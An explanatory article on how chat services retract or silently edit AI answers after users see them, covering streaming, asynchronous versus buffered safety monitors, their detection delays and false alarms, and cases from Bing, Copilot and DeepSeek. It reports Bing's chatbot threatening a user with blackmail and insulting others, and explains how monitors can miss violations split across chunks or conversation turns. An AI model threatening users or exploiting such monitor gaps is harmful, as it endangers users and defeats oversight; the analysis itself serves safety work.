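# Editing or retracting a chatbot's answer after the user has seen it

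## How an answer reaches the user, and which copies of it can be changed

Some AI chat services change or remove an answer after the user has started reading it, usually because a monitor has flagged it. A monitor is a classifier, rule or human reviewer, separate from the model's own answer, that judges whether text breaks a policy or is wrong. A late flag is a verdict that arrives once the text is already on the user's device. The operator (the company that runs the service) can then remove or overwrite the text, or leave it in place and tell the user that it was wrong.

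Several early cases came from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which gained a chat mode built on OpenAI's technology on February 7, 2023. A week later, New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose spent about two hours talking to the chatbot, and the paper published the 10,000-word transcript, as Roose told The Ringer (2023). Roose asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's idea of a part of the mind that a person hides from the world, and the chatbot listed destructive acts, including hacking into computers and spreading misinformation. Fox News quoted Roose as recalling, "Then, the message vanishes." After a further question, the chatbot wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes. This time, Roose wrote, "Microsoft's safety filter appeared to kick in and deleted the message", and a generic error message replaced it. BigDATAwire's *Has Microsoft’s New Bing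 ‘Chat Mode’ Already Gone Off the Rails?* (2023) also describes two deletions in the conversation.

Other people saw the same thing that week. Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, received a message threatening blackmail and exposure, and then the message disappeared. The Register's *Microsoft's new AI BingBot berates users and lies* (2023) quotes the replacement, "I am sorry, I don't know how to discuss this topic", which was followed by a suggestion to look on bing.com. An Associated Press report published by NBC DFW, *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, describes a toxic answer that lasted only seconds before the chatbot gave a "fun fact" about a breakfast cereal mascot's full name.

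The replacement in Lazar's case reads like an ordinary refusal, so anyone who looked away for those few seconds would have had no reason to think there had been another answer. A change that leaves the user no sign of it is a silent edit. The alternative is a removal marker, a visible placeholder showing that something was removed or changed.

Journalists disagreed about what deleted the answers. BigDATAwire and TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* attributed the deletions to the chatbot, while Roose guessed that a separate filter was responsible. Roose's explanation is much more likely, because a language model only produces text and does not control what a screen does with text it has already received. Microsoft's comment to Fox News was about the good feedback from testers and did not mention the deletions. Its public remedy was to shorten conversations,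 at first to five questions per session and 50 per day.

### From the model to the screen

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. OpenAI estimates that a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 150-word answer takes roughly 200 tokens. The model runs on a server, a computer in a data center. The user reads the answer in a client program, such as a phone app or a web page, which displays whatever the server sends.

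By default, OpenAI's interface for software developers sends an answer only when it is complete, according to OpenAI's guide *Streaming responses*, so the user waits in front of an empty screen while the model writes. The server can instead stream the answer, sending it piece by piece as the model writes it. In the guide's example, a short joke arrives in twelve pieces, most of them single words. The client program adds each piece to the end of the text already on the screen, so the answer seems to be typed as the user watches.

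Every part of an answer that has reached the user's device counts as delivered output, even if the answer is unfinished. A fragment is harder to check than a whole answer, which is one reason flags come late.

The guide lists 24 kinds of message that the server can send to the client program, such as those that announce the start of an answer, add text to it, or report an error. These are examples, and the full reference has more, but none of the 24 takes back text already sent. An operator that wants to remove delivered text therefore has to build a way to do it, for instance a client program that can clear a message and show something else when the server sends an instruction. Bing's client program must have had something similar. This works only while the client program is running and connected. If the user has closed the laptop, the text can't be removed until the page next loads. If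 the client is a developer's own script that prints each piece into a text window, the operator may have no way to remove the text at all.

### The copies of one answer

By the time the answer is complete, the screen is only one of the places that hold it.

Most chat services also store the conversation on the server, so that the user can return to it later or on another device. The client program redraws the screen from this stored copy when the user reloads the page, so an edit made only in the open window would disappear. A lasting edit has to change the stored copy as well.

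The model context is the conversation history that the model receives when it writes its next answer. The model generally does not retain its earlier answers, so in the basic arrangement that Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes, the developer's program sends the full history, including those answers, with every new question. A developer can alter the earlier answers or write them by hand, and the model has no separate record of the originals to compare them with. An operator can therefore remove an answer from the screen and still send it to the model, or leave it on the screen and omit it from the history the model receives.

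When the Associated Press reporter later asked Bing's chatbot about its hostile answers, it replied, "I don't recall having a conversation with The Associated Press". This was probably because the earlier conversation was not in the model context of the new one.

Newer arrangements save the developer from resending the conversation history with each request, but they differ in how easily anyone can change that history afterward. OpenAI offers two. A developer can keep a stored conversation on OpenAI's servers and add to it, or can link each new request to the previous response, forming a chain. According to a contributor to *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers can delete older messages from a stored conversation but not from a chain. If that is right, an operator that chooses a chain can't remove an answer that is later flagged from the model's context without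 rebuilding the history by hand.

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, counting both the conversation history and the new answer. For one 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the limit was 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 English words. To keep long conversations going, OpenAI can condense earlier turns into a compact, encrypted item that preserves the important parts but that it does not intend people to read. A statement the operator has deleted from the history could survive in this item, and a text search would not find it.

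The log is the operator's stored record of what was generated, shown, flagged and changed. The operator's staff use it, and an auditor or a court may use it later, but the user normally never sees it. When a company builds its chatbot on another company's model, both may keep records. OpenAI saves each response for 30 days by default, and the developer can view it on a logs page or turn the saving off. Responses that belong to a stored conversation have no 30-day limit. A saved response shows only what the model wrote, so the operator needs its own record of what the client program displayed and for how long.

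Finally, the operator cannot change copies outside its systems, such as screenshots, emails, printouts and text pasted into a document. Lazar was recording the screen when the threat appeared and posted the recording to Twitter, which is how TIME came to report on a message that Bing had deleted.

### What the operator can do

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a liquid medicine to give a child with a fever. The right dose of this made-up medicine is 5 milliliters, but the chatbot's answer gives 10. The answer is about 150 words long and finishes within a few seconds. The parent reads it and pastes the line with the dose into a text message to the child's grandmother, who will be looking after the child that afternoon. Thirty seconds after the dose appeared on the screen, a monitor flags it as wrong.

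Stopping the stream, which means sending no more of the answer, is the mildest thing an operator can do. It is too late here because the answer is complete. If the system had flagged the answer partway through, the parent would not have received the rest of the text, but the wrong dose would have stayed on the screen.

Retraction removes all or part of the delivered output from the user's view. Replacement puts other text in its place. Bing's stock refusal replaced a whole message, but an operator can also rewrite a single passage and leave the rest alone, in this case by changing a "10" to a "5". A rewrite makes the smallest visible change and is perhaps the easiest edit to miss, because the parent might look back at the same paragraph in the same place with only the number changed.

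The other two options leave the original answer in place. A label is a notice attached to the answer, such as a line above it warning that the dose may be wrong. An appended correction is a later message in the conversation saying that the earlier dose was wrong and giving the right one.

The following table shows what each action would leave behind. Where a cell gives alternatives, the operator has to choose between them.

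| Action | On the screen | In the model context | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the stream | 10 ml, since the answer had finished | 10 ml | 10 ml, the flag and the late attempt to stop |
| Retraction of the whole answer | A gap or a removal marker | 10 ml, or nothing if the operator deletes it there too | 10 ml and the removal, or only a gap if the operator erases the original |
| Replacement with a stock refusal | The refusal | 10 ml, or the refusal | Both texts, or the refusal alone |
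| Rewriting the passage | 5 ml | 10 ml, or 5 ml | Both doses, or 5 ml alone |
| Labeling | 10 ml with a warning | 10 ml, with the warning only if the operator adds it | 10 ml and the label |
| Appended correction | 10 ml, and 5 ml further down | 10 ml, with the correction only if the operator adds it | Both messages |

Changing one copy of an answer but not the others can cause harm. Suppose the operator changes the dose on the parent's screen from 10 milliliters to 5 but forgets to update the model's context. The parent then asks how much medicine four doses come to. The model answers 40 milliliters because its history still has the old dose, while the dose on the screen implies 20. Neither the parent nor the model has the information needed to identify the cause.

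An error in the log goes unnoticed until somebody asks what happened. If the operator overwrites the original answer in the log, the log will show that the chatbot gave the correct dose all along. A parent who complained would have to dispute the operator's own files, perhaps with only a text message as evidence.

The table has no column for that text message because the grandmother's phone shows 10 milliliters whatever the operator does. Only the parent can correct the message, and the parent must first learn that the dose was wrong. A parent who looks at the conversation again can learn this from a label or an appended correction, but not from a silent edit. The gap left by a bare retraction might make the parent wonder what happened, but it doesn't show which of the removed sentences was wrong.

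The operator makes all of these changes without the user asking for them. Many chat programs also let users reword an earlier question, delete a conversation, or request a new answer to the same question. The old answer may then disappear from view as completely as in a retraction, but the user knows this because they asked for the change. A new answer also doesn't imply any judgment of the old one. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can produce 10 milliliters on one attempt and 5 on the next without any monitor having checked either answer.

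## Why a monitor flags text after it has been shown

A monitor needs time to judge a piece of text. A buffered check holds the text on the server until the monitor has passed it, which delays every answer, including the great majority with nothing wrong in them. An asynchronous check runs while the text is already appearing on the user's screen, so some bad text is shown before the monitor flags it. Late flags come mainly from asynchronous checks, but they can also occur with buffering.

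### Hold the text or send it

Microsoft's developer guide *Content streaming* describes two ways to filter answers from the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service. By default, the service collects a chunk of the answer, filters it, and then either releases the chunk or returns an error. Developers can instead choose Asynchronous Filter, which sends each token immediately and the filter's verdicts afterward. Forbidden text can therefore appear briefly before it is flagged, which the guide's troubleshooting section calls "expected behavior". Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any application that cannot remove text after showing it. Its examples of uses for the asynchronous mode are internal programming tools and creative writing assistants.

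Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers the same choice and also buffers by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In its asynchronous mode, a flag blocks later chunks, but the user keeps the earlier ones. AWS does not support masking in this mode, which means covering up sensitive information, such as a phone number, before the text leaves the server. In asynchronous mode, the number may reach the user's device before the check finishes.

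NVIDIA publishes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding monitors to a chatbot. When a developer turns on streaming with output checks, the toolkit by default sends each chunk of 200 tokens to the user before checking it, as NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains. If a chunk fails, the toolkit sends an error message and ends the stream. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* leaves it to the developer to deal with the text already sent. Developers can make the toolkit check first by setting an option called `stream_first` to false. Those who don't change it are running an asynchronous check, perhaps without realizing it.

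Developers also have a reason to move away from buffering, which makes an answer arrive in lumps. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, is for developers whose Azure answers arrive slowly and in big chunks. It passes on other users' advice to fix this by changing the filter from the default to Asynchronous Filter. Developers who make this change to speed up a chatbot will also start getting late flags.

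### A late flag, message by message

Microsoft's guide prints the messages its server sends when a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", a Beatles song. First come the tokens of the answer, with no verdicts attached. Then comes a message with no text in it. It rates the answer "safe" for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and it carries three numbers:

- `start_offset` is 65 and `end_offset` is 1056. These mark the stretch of text that the verdicts cover.
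- `check_offset` is 65. This is the point up to which the service has fully checked the text.

The service counts characters from the beginning of the prompt, not the answer. The user's question is 33 characters long, and the offset is 65. In the guide's other sample, the question is 14 characters long and the first offset is 44. The service probably adds about 30 characters of formatting to each question, in which case 65 is where the answer begins. A client program has to allow for this to find the flagged passage on the screen.

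The next message has the same three numbers but a different verdict. The filter for protected material, which looks for known texts such as song lyrics, has found a match, and the stream ends. The flagged text is 991 characters long, or about 185 words. The user's device already had all of it, since these verdicts apply only to text the server has sent.

A careless developer could misread the first of the two messages as clearing the answer. It rates 991 characters "safe" in four categories, but the next message flags the same characters. The relevant field is `check_offset`, which was still at 65, so no part of the answer had cleared every filter. In the other sample, a harmless answer about color, the server marks the answer complete before it sends the last verdicts, so a user could be copying a finished answer while the filter is still checking it.

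The offsets are also coarse. In the "Hey Jude" sample, they cover everything from the start of the answer onward, so they don't show which line triggered the flag.

Microsoft guarantees that the signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the 991 characters in the sample are just within that limit. The guarantee covers only timing, so it doesn't help when the filter fails to recognize a violation. Microsoft also warns that its copyright commitment to customers might not cover text flagged this late.

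### How much text gets out

A simple bound shows how much text an asynchronous check can expose. Suppose the monitor checks the answer every *C* characters, the model writes *v* characters per second, and each check takes *t* seconds. In the worst case, the bad passage starts just after one check has begun its chunk. Up to *C* characters then appear before the next check starts, and another *v* × *t* characters appear while it runs:

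exposed text ≤ *C* + *v* × *t*

If a model writes 80 tokens (about 320 characters) per second and a monitor needs a quarter of a second per check, the model writes 80 characters during each check. With NVIDIA's default of 200 tokens per chunk, or roughly 800 characters, up to 880 characters can reach the user before the monitor flags the text. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a much shorter default interval of 50 characters for the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). If an operator ran checks asynchronously at that interval, the maximum would be 130 characters. The table converts these figures into reading time at 240 words per minute.

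| Interval between checks | Most text exposed | In words | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 characters (AWS's default for agents) | 130 characters | 24 | 6 seconds |
| 200 tokens (NVIDIA's default) | 880 characters | 165 | 41 seconds |
| Microsoft's promised window | About 1,000 characters | 188 | 47 seconds |

The model writes much faster than anyone reads. It produces the 880 characters in under three seconds, and in that time the user reads about 11 words. If the client program removes the passage as soon as the flag arrives, most users will have read no more than a line. If the flag only stops the stream, the whole passage, which takes 41 seconds to read, stays on the screen. Some users will have taken in more than average, such as a parent looking for a dose who goes straight to the number.

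The interval determines which part of the bound an operator should work on. Nearly all the exposure at 200 tokens comes from the chunk size, so a faster monitor would hardly help, whereas most of the exposure at 50 characters comes from the checking time.

Shorter intervals require more computing, since an answer of 8,000 characters needs 10 checks at the longer interval and 160 at the shorter one. Rescanning the whole answer at each check adds further computing. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, timed two versions of a monitor that looks for forbidden patterns of words. On a text of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, the version that rescanned everything took 96.6 milliseconds, and the version that kept track of its place took 30.2. With 512-character chunks, rescanning was faster.

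The bound assumes that the monitor recognizes a violation at the first check that includes it. Often there isn't yet enough text for that.

### Verdicts that need more text

Frost gives an example in which the verdict changes as the answer grows. The rule forbids any answer that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. The model's first chunk is "color", which matches half of the rule. The second is an "s" and a space, which makes the word "colors" and undoes the match. The third is "color" followed by a space, so later text can't undo the match. The fourth is "shape", and the monitor blocks it at once, although the next letter could have been an "s", making the word "shapes", which the rule allows.

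Frost's monitor is a buffered check that withholds the chunk completing the forbidden pair. By then, the word "color" is already on the user's screen. If the rule forbade showing a patient's name with a diagnosis, the user would already have the name. Buffering stops only the last piece of a violation, so an operator that wants the earlier pieces removed has to retract them.

Meaning is harder to judge from fragments than spelling is. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that begins by condemning poaching as illegal and damaging to local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people who want to do it anyway. A monitor that judged the first sentence alone would be right to pass it. An alarming sentence can also turn out to be a quotation that the next sentence rejects.

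NVIDIA advises developers to use chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as looking for made-up facts. Chunks of 128 tokens give a faster answer, but the monitor may miss a violation that spans two chunks. To reduce this risk, the toolkit includes the last 50 tokens of each chunk in the next check, so the monitor has both halves of a split sentence. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, which covers most sentences, but the monitor will miss a claim on the first page of an answer that contradicts one on the third.

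Other verdicts depend on material outside the answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter for "ungrounded" statements, which are inaccurate or missing from the source documents the customer supplied. The filter needs those documents as well as the answer. In the example of the child's medicine, the dose might be correct for a weaker syrup that the answer mentions two sentences later, or wrong only because of the child's weight, which the parent gave six messages earlier.

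### Monitors built for unfinished answers

Most monitors are trained on complete answers and do badly on partial ones. Li and colleagues trained a language model to judge complete answers, and it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. When they ran the same kind of detector after each token of an answer, it wrongly flagged 37%. The rate was higher because the detector had been trained on complete answers and because each additional token gave it another chance to make a mistake.

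An alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, was trained on 29,000 pairs of questions and answers with a label on every word. A language model picked out the harmful sentences, and a program then labeled the nouns, verbs and other content words in them as harmful. During training, one component scored single tokens, another judged the whole answer, and the training procedure penalized disagreement between the two. This could help the token scorer learn something about how answers tend to turn out. In use, only the token scorer runs, and it stops the answer after counting a set number of harmful tokens.

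The operator chooses that number. As Li and colleagues raised it from 1 toward 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer after 18% of its tokens. The harmful answers in the data are about 415 words long, so a user would have seen roughly 75 words of a typical one. About half of the stops came within the first 10% of the answer, and a few came at the end.

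In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to find the token at which an answer turns harmful. To label their training data, they cut harmful answers off after each token and had several language models write endings. They marked the first token after which at least 85% of the endings were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text so far to be unsafe on its own. The resulting monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks each token as it arrives. It flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, so that one mistaken judgment can't stop a good answer.

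Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 answers, and the monitor's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of them. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder to monitor because reasoning text is long and informal. The monitor caught about 67% of those within 128 tokens.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built StreamGuard, a monitor that forecasts how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. For each partial answer in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each, scored all 16 for harm, and trained StreamGuard to predict the average. It can therefore give a high score to an opening that promises instructions for a bomb before the first instruction appears. When they trained it on the highest score instead of the average, it caught more harmful answers in time but also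 wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless ones, up from 4.5%.

A comparison of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream tested both on the same 813 harmful answers. A flag counted as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence, so with an asynchronous check, nearly all of that sentence can be on the screen before an "on time" flag arrives. In 91% of these answers, the first sentence was already harmful, so the comparison is a poor guide to answers that go wrong halfway through, like the one about poaching.

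*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns to buffering, but with little added delay. The server holds back one sentence at a time, and the model writes the next while the monitor checks it. In the paper's simulation, an average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. Overlapping the two jobs added only 36 milliseconds, at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. The user also waits for the first sentence to be complete, which takes about half a second for a slow model. With delays this small, an operator has little reason to choose an asynchronous check for anything a monitor can recognize within a sentence or two.

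The table gives the main results for the largest version of each monitor in these comparisons. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Monitor | F1 | How early it flags harmful answers | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 97.2 | After 18% of the tokens, on average | 2.8% | 2.3% |
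| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 80.4 | 89.9% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 81.9 | 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| SentGuard | 88.7 on complete answers | 90.5% within the first two sentences | Up to 6.8% still unflagged after six sentences, depending on the test | 7.4% |

Only the rows for Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard come from the same tests. The Streaming Content Monitor earned its high scores on answers from the same collection as its training data, which are easier to judge than unfamiliar ones. Scores can vary more between tests than between monitors. When Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard-Stream themselves, it caught 92% of harmful answers within two sentences on one set and 37% on another, which they had built to include reasoning text.

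### Flags that come minutes or days later

All of these monitors finish within moments of the answer. Other flags come much later, when the exposure bound no longer matters because the user has had time to read the whole answer and act on it.

Some violations only show up across a whole conversation. A user might split a forbidden request into ten questions, each with a harmless answer, and a monitor that checks one answer at a time would pass all ten. A review of the full conversation could catch the pattern, but the user would already have seen the answers, perhaps an hour earlier. In addition to its filter, Microsoft monitors for "content and behaviors" that suggest someone is breaking its terms.

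Late flags can also follow a filter failure. If Microsoft's filter is down or can't finish in time, the answer goes out anyway, with an error note that it has not been filtered. An operator that notices the note can rerun the check later, and may then get a flag for an answer that somebody has already read. This can happen in the default mode too, so even an operator that buffers everything needs a plan for late flags.

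Human reviewers work through a queue, and some reviews may not start until a user complains. Suppose a pharmacist sees the grandmother's text message the next morning and reports the dose. The child may have had several doses by then. A flag this late can still prevent the next dose, but only if the family hears about it.

Factual errors can surface even later. An answer might rely on a study that a journal retracts the following week, or on a dosing chart that the manufacturer later corrects. A monitor that checked the answer against the best sources available that day would have passed it. Once the error is known, the operator has to find every answer that repeated it, which may mean searching thousands of conversations that each word it differently. Searching for "10 milliliters" would miss "two teaspoons" and would turn up answers about other medicines for which that dose is correct.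 The operator would also have to distinguish answers that were wrong when given from those that have since gone out of date, such as last month's train times.

### How many flags are wrong

A monitor with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags, because harmful answers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If the operator retracts every flagged answer, only 16% of the roughly 595 retractions remove harmful text, and the rest remove harmless answers.

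Catching more of the harmful answers barely raises the share of flagged answers that are harmful. A monitor that caught all 100 would raise that share to 17%. To raise it to half, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.5% to just under 0.1%.

The false alarm rate that matters here is the rate per answer, and each answer is checked many times. If each check had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks were independent, then 16 checks would wrongly flag 7.7% of harmless answers. Checks on the same answer overlap a great deal, so the true figure would be lower, but checking more often still causes more false alarms and takes more computing.

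Published rates of false alarms are mostly well above 0.5%. In tests by Yu and colleagues, SentGuard's rate ranged from 4.5% to 15.2%, and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model used as a monitor without special training, had rates between 7% and 29%. The Streaming Content Monitor had the lowest rate in the table, at 2.3%, and 97% of its flags were correct. But 44% of the answers in Li and colleagues' data were harmful. If only 0.1% were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

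That calculation is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary chatbot. The test sets contain many harmless answers that respond to harmful questions or use alarming words, and a request for a soup recipe is much less likely to set off a monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports this kind of difference within chemistry. Monitors trained using a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. There were few extra refusals in ordinary traffic. Larger versions of the monitors generally made fewer of these mistakes.

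Most people might therefore never see a wrongful retraction, while a chemist could lose a quarter of the answers to legitimate technical questions.

An operator could have people confirm each flag before retracting an answer. In the made-up example, a service with a million answers per day would get about 5,900 flags. At two minutes each, checking them would take nearly 200 hours a day, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. Harmful answers would also stay on users' screens until a reviewer reached them.

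## What happens on the user's screen

A flag changes the screen only if some program receives it, works out which text it covers and tells the user's device what to do. A developer can easily leave this part unbuilt. Theory Delta's *Enabling streaming in the OpenAI Agents SDK* (2026) concludes from a reading of the code that turning on streaming makes the checks in an OpenAI toolkit for building AI agents asynchronous. If a check fails, the toolkit reports an error to the developer's program, which is responsible for clearing the screen. The finding is tentative because the unnamed reviewer did not run the toolkit to confirm it.

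### A design with checks before and after display

In February 2026, the business software company Salesforce received a US patent on a system that handles the whole sequence. The patent, *Synchronous and asynchronous content filtering* (2026), names Chaney Lin as the inventor. It describes a design, and it is not evidence that any Salesforce product works this way. The steps are:

1. The model writes a token. The server passes it to a first group of monitors, which run buffered checks, and to a "state component", which records every token and which monitors have judged it.
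2. Each monitor waits until it has enough text to judge. In Lin's example, a profanity monitor needs five tokens and a monitor for factual accuracy needs 20.
3. Once the whole first group has reported, the state component releases the token to the user's screen. If any one monitor objects, it blocks the token.
4. The released token also goes to a second group of monitors, which run asynchronous checks.
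5. If any monitor in the second group objects, the state component instructs the client program to remove the flagged tokens from the screen.
6. When the answer is complete, the server runs monitors over all of it and can send a revised version to replace what the user has been reading.

Users or their employers can choose which monitors run before display and which run after. Someone who never wants to see hate speech but tolerates some swearing would run the hate speech monitor before display and the profanity monitor after. Users can also request custom monitors, for example to hide movie spoilers or sports scores. Those would have to run before display, because a user can read a score in half a second.

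Lin gives a small example of step 5 in which an asynchronous monitor needs two tokens to reach a verdict. The first token appears on the screen while the monitor waits for the second. After the second appears, the monitor flags the pair, and the client program removes both. The model keeps writing, so the third token appears alone. If the flagged text were "Give 10 milliliters" and the model continued with "every six hours", the parent in the medicine example would be left with only "every six hours".

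The final pass could repair a sentence like that. It also covers the last few tokens of an answer, which may never be checked asynchronously because they may not fill a monitor's buffer. But it means any part of the answer can still change after the last word has appeared.

Before the final pass, the server can signal that a check is under way by showing a pop-up or progress bar, graying out buttons, or disabling copy and paste. None of these shows the user afterward which words, if any, changed.

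The patent's independent claims do not require even this notice. A patent protects what its numbered claims describe. An independent claim stands alone, while a dependent claim adds a condition to another claim. The three independent claims here cover checking text before and after display, judging the complete answer and generating a modified version. Notifying the user and removing text from the user's device appear only in dependent claims, so a system that revised answers without notice could still fall within the independent claims. Disabling a button would be enough to meet the notice condition in the dependent claims.

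This is weak evidence of what Salesforce thinks users should be told, because patent lawyers put as few conditions as possible into independent claims. Each extra condition makes a claim easier for a competitor to avoid.

### The message that changes the display

OpenAI's basic streaming guide lists no event that retracts text, but ChatKit, its software for building chat windows, has two. According to OpenAI's *Thread stream events*, `ThreadItemRemovedEvent` deletes an item from the conversation, and `ThreadItemReplacedEvent` replaces an item with another at the same place. An item is a whole unit, such as a message, so to change a "10" to a "5", the operator would resend the entire message with that number changed.

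ChatKit's server saves each of these changes to the stored conversation before sending the change to the client program, so the edited version should still be there when the user reloads the page. The server normally saves an answer only once it is complete, so if the operator removes it before then, the stored conversation may never have contained it.

In IBM's Watson Orchestrate, a platform for building AI agents, a developer can alter an answer just before it appears. IBM warns that the stored copy stays the same unless the developer also saves the change, and that the system does not automatically record that an edit took place.

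The Chinese cloud provider Alibaba Cloud tells customers what to do when an application detects a threat in a chatbot's answer. According to its *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs*, the application should stop generating at once, then "revoke" any harmful text already on the screen or replace it with a preset response that complies with the rules. The instruction doesn't include telling the user that an answer was there.

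Alibaba Cloud's *Content moderation* (2025) describes how this works in the company's firewall, a program that inspects what passes between the model and the user. If the customer chooses "Block" for streamed answers, the firewall sends the harmful chunk and then a special message that signals the client program to withdraw it. The client program must then stop receiving the answer, clear or overwrite the unsafe text, and show the substitute text that came with the message. The sample substitute is a blunt removal marker, "The content is illegal. The response has been revoked!", but the customer can write a different one.

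The sample follows the format of Dify, a platform for building chatbots. In Dify's *Send Chat Message*, the replacement message is called `message_replace`, and it overwrites the answer so far. Dify sends a streamed answer to the operator's monitor in chunks of 100 characters. In Dify's examples, the monitor can return either a preset refusal ("Your content violates our usage policy.") or a rewritten answer that covers only the sensitive part, such as a Social Security number (`My SSN is ***-**-****.`). For one type of app, the replacement message also has a field for a reason, which a client program could show to the user.

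### DeepSeek

The best-documented cases of a chatbot deleting an answer as the user watches come from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when DeepSeek was asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it began typing out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted the text and showed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope". Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a Reddit user's screen recording of the same thing happening to an answer about "Tank Man", the protester photographed in front of a line of tanks.

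For *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?* (Li, 2025), a reporter for the German broadcaster DW tested the chatbot on a wider range of subjects in both Chinese and English. In Chinese, it mostly refused political questions or repeated the government's position, so there was little to retract. In English, it often wrote a long, critical answer and then retracted it. A 677-word answer about the camps in Xinjiang used the terms "mass detention" and "forced assimilation", but two seconds after it was complete, "Let's talk about something else" replaced it. An 800-word history of Tibet disappeared just as quickly.

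A user had more than two seconds to read the answer, because the text appeared on the screen while the model was still writing. If DeepSeek wrote 80 tokens per second, the Xinjiang answer took about 11 seconds to appear. Someone reading at 240 words per minute would have read about 53 words, or 8% of the answer, before it disappeared. That reader could have learned that the answer discussed mass detention, but not what it said about it.

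The deletions were inconsistent. Li asked five political questions about Taiwan in English and got a detailed answer to each, but two of the answers then disappeared. Ars Technica's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer* describes a stock message replacing an answer as soon as the answer was fully displayed. When the reporters sent the same prompt in a new chat, they got a full answer that stayed on the screen. The monitor probably passed the second answer because its wording was different.

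The deletions that reporters saw probably came from a separate monitor attached to DeepSeek's app and website, because the underlying model, R1, rarely returned an empty reply when tested. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, studied R1, which anyone can download and run without the company's app. They collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but three other companies' models did not treat as harmful. R1 answered 97% of them with a standardized positive statement about China and explicitly refused the rest. This kind of censorship is part of the model and leaves nothing on the screen to delete. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's official interface for developers, and only 12 of 646 sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply.

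Auditors who use only the developer interface could miss such a monitor. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracks DeepSeek this way because informal trials suggested that the interface gave the same results as the website, but the results probably differ when an answer appears on the website and then vanishes.

The more recent evidence is weaker. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Censors Tiananmen Content, Shares Data with Beijing* (2025), an incident database entry, mentions a brief factual answer before the censorship resumed, but an AI system wrote the entry's summary. Intelligibberish's *The Invisible Censor* (2026), a blog post from March, describes an answer about the dissident Liu Xiaobo disappearing mid-sentence. The careful tests all date from early 2025, and DeepSeek may have changed its app since then.

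### Copilot and ChatGPT

Microsoft kept retracting answers after it renamed Bing's chatbot Copilot. In February 2024, a Reddit user wrote that Copilot would answer an inappropriate question in detail and retract the answer within seconds. A reporter got the same result on a Windows 11 computer, according to Windows Report's *Another Copilot bug reported, it retracts responses to inappropriate questions* (2024). Copilot refused some other sensitive questions immediately. ChatGPT answered most of the questions that Copilot had refused or whose answers it had retracted. In a few cases, ChatGPT added a warning that the answer might violate its policy but left the answer in place.

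A larger audit shows how hard it is to detect retraction afterward. For *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) asked Copilot 100 questions about the 2024 EU and US elections in ten languages, twice each. From Copilot's web page code, they inferred that Microsoft had added a separate layer that replaced election answers with a stock refusal. It blocked 93% of the EU questions asked in English but only 23% of those asked in Greek. When they tested a smaller set of EU questions three months later, the rate in English had dropped from 90% to 30%, with no public explanation.

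The audit counted refusals but did not record whether an answer had appeared before each one. If a program saves only the final page, a refusal that replaced an answer looks the same as one that blocked it. To measure retraction, an auditor has to record the screen or save the stream as it arrives.

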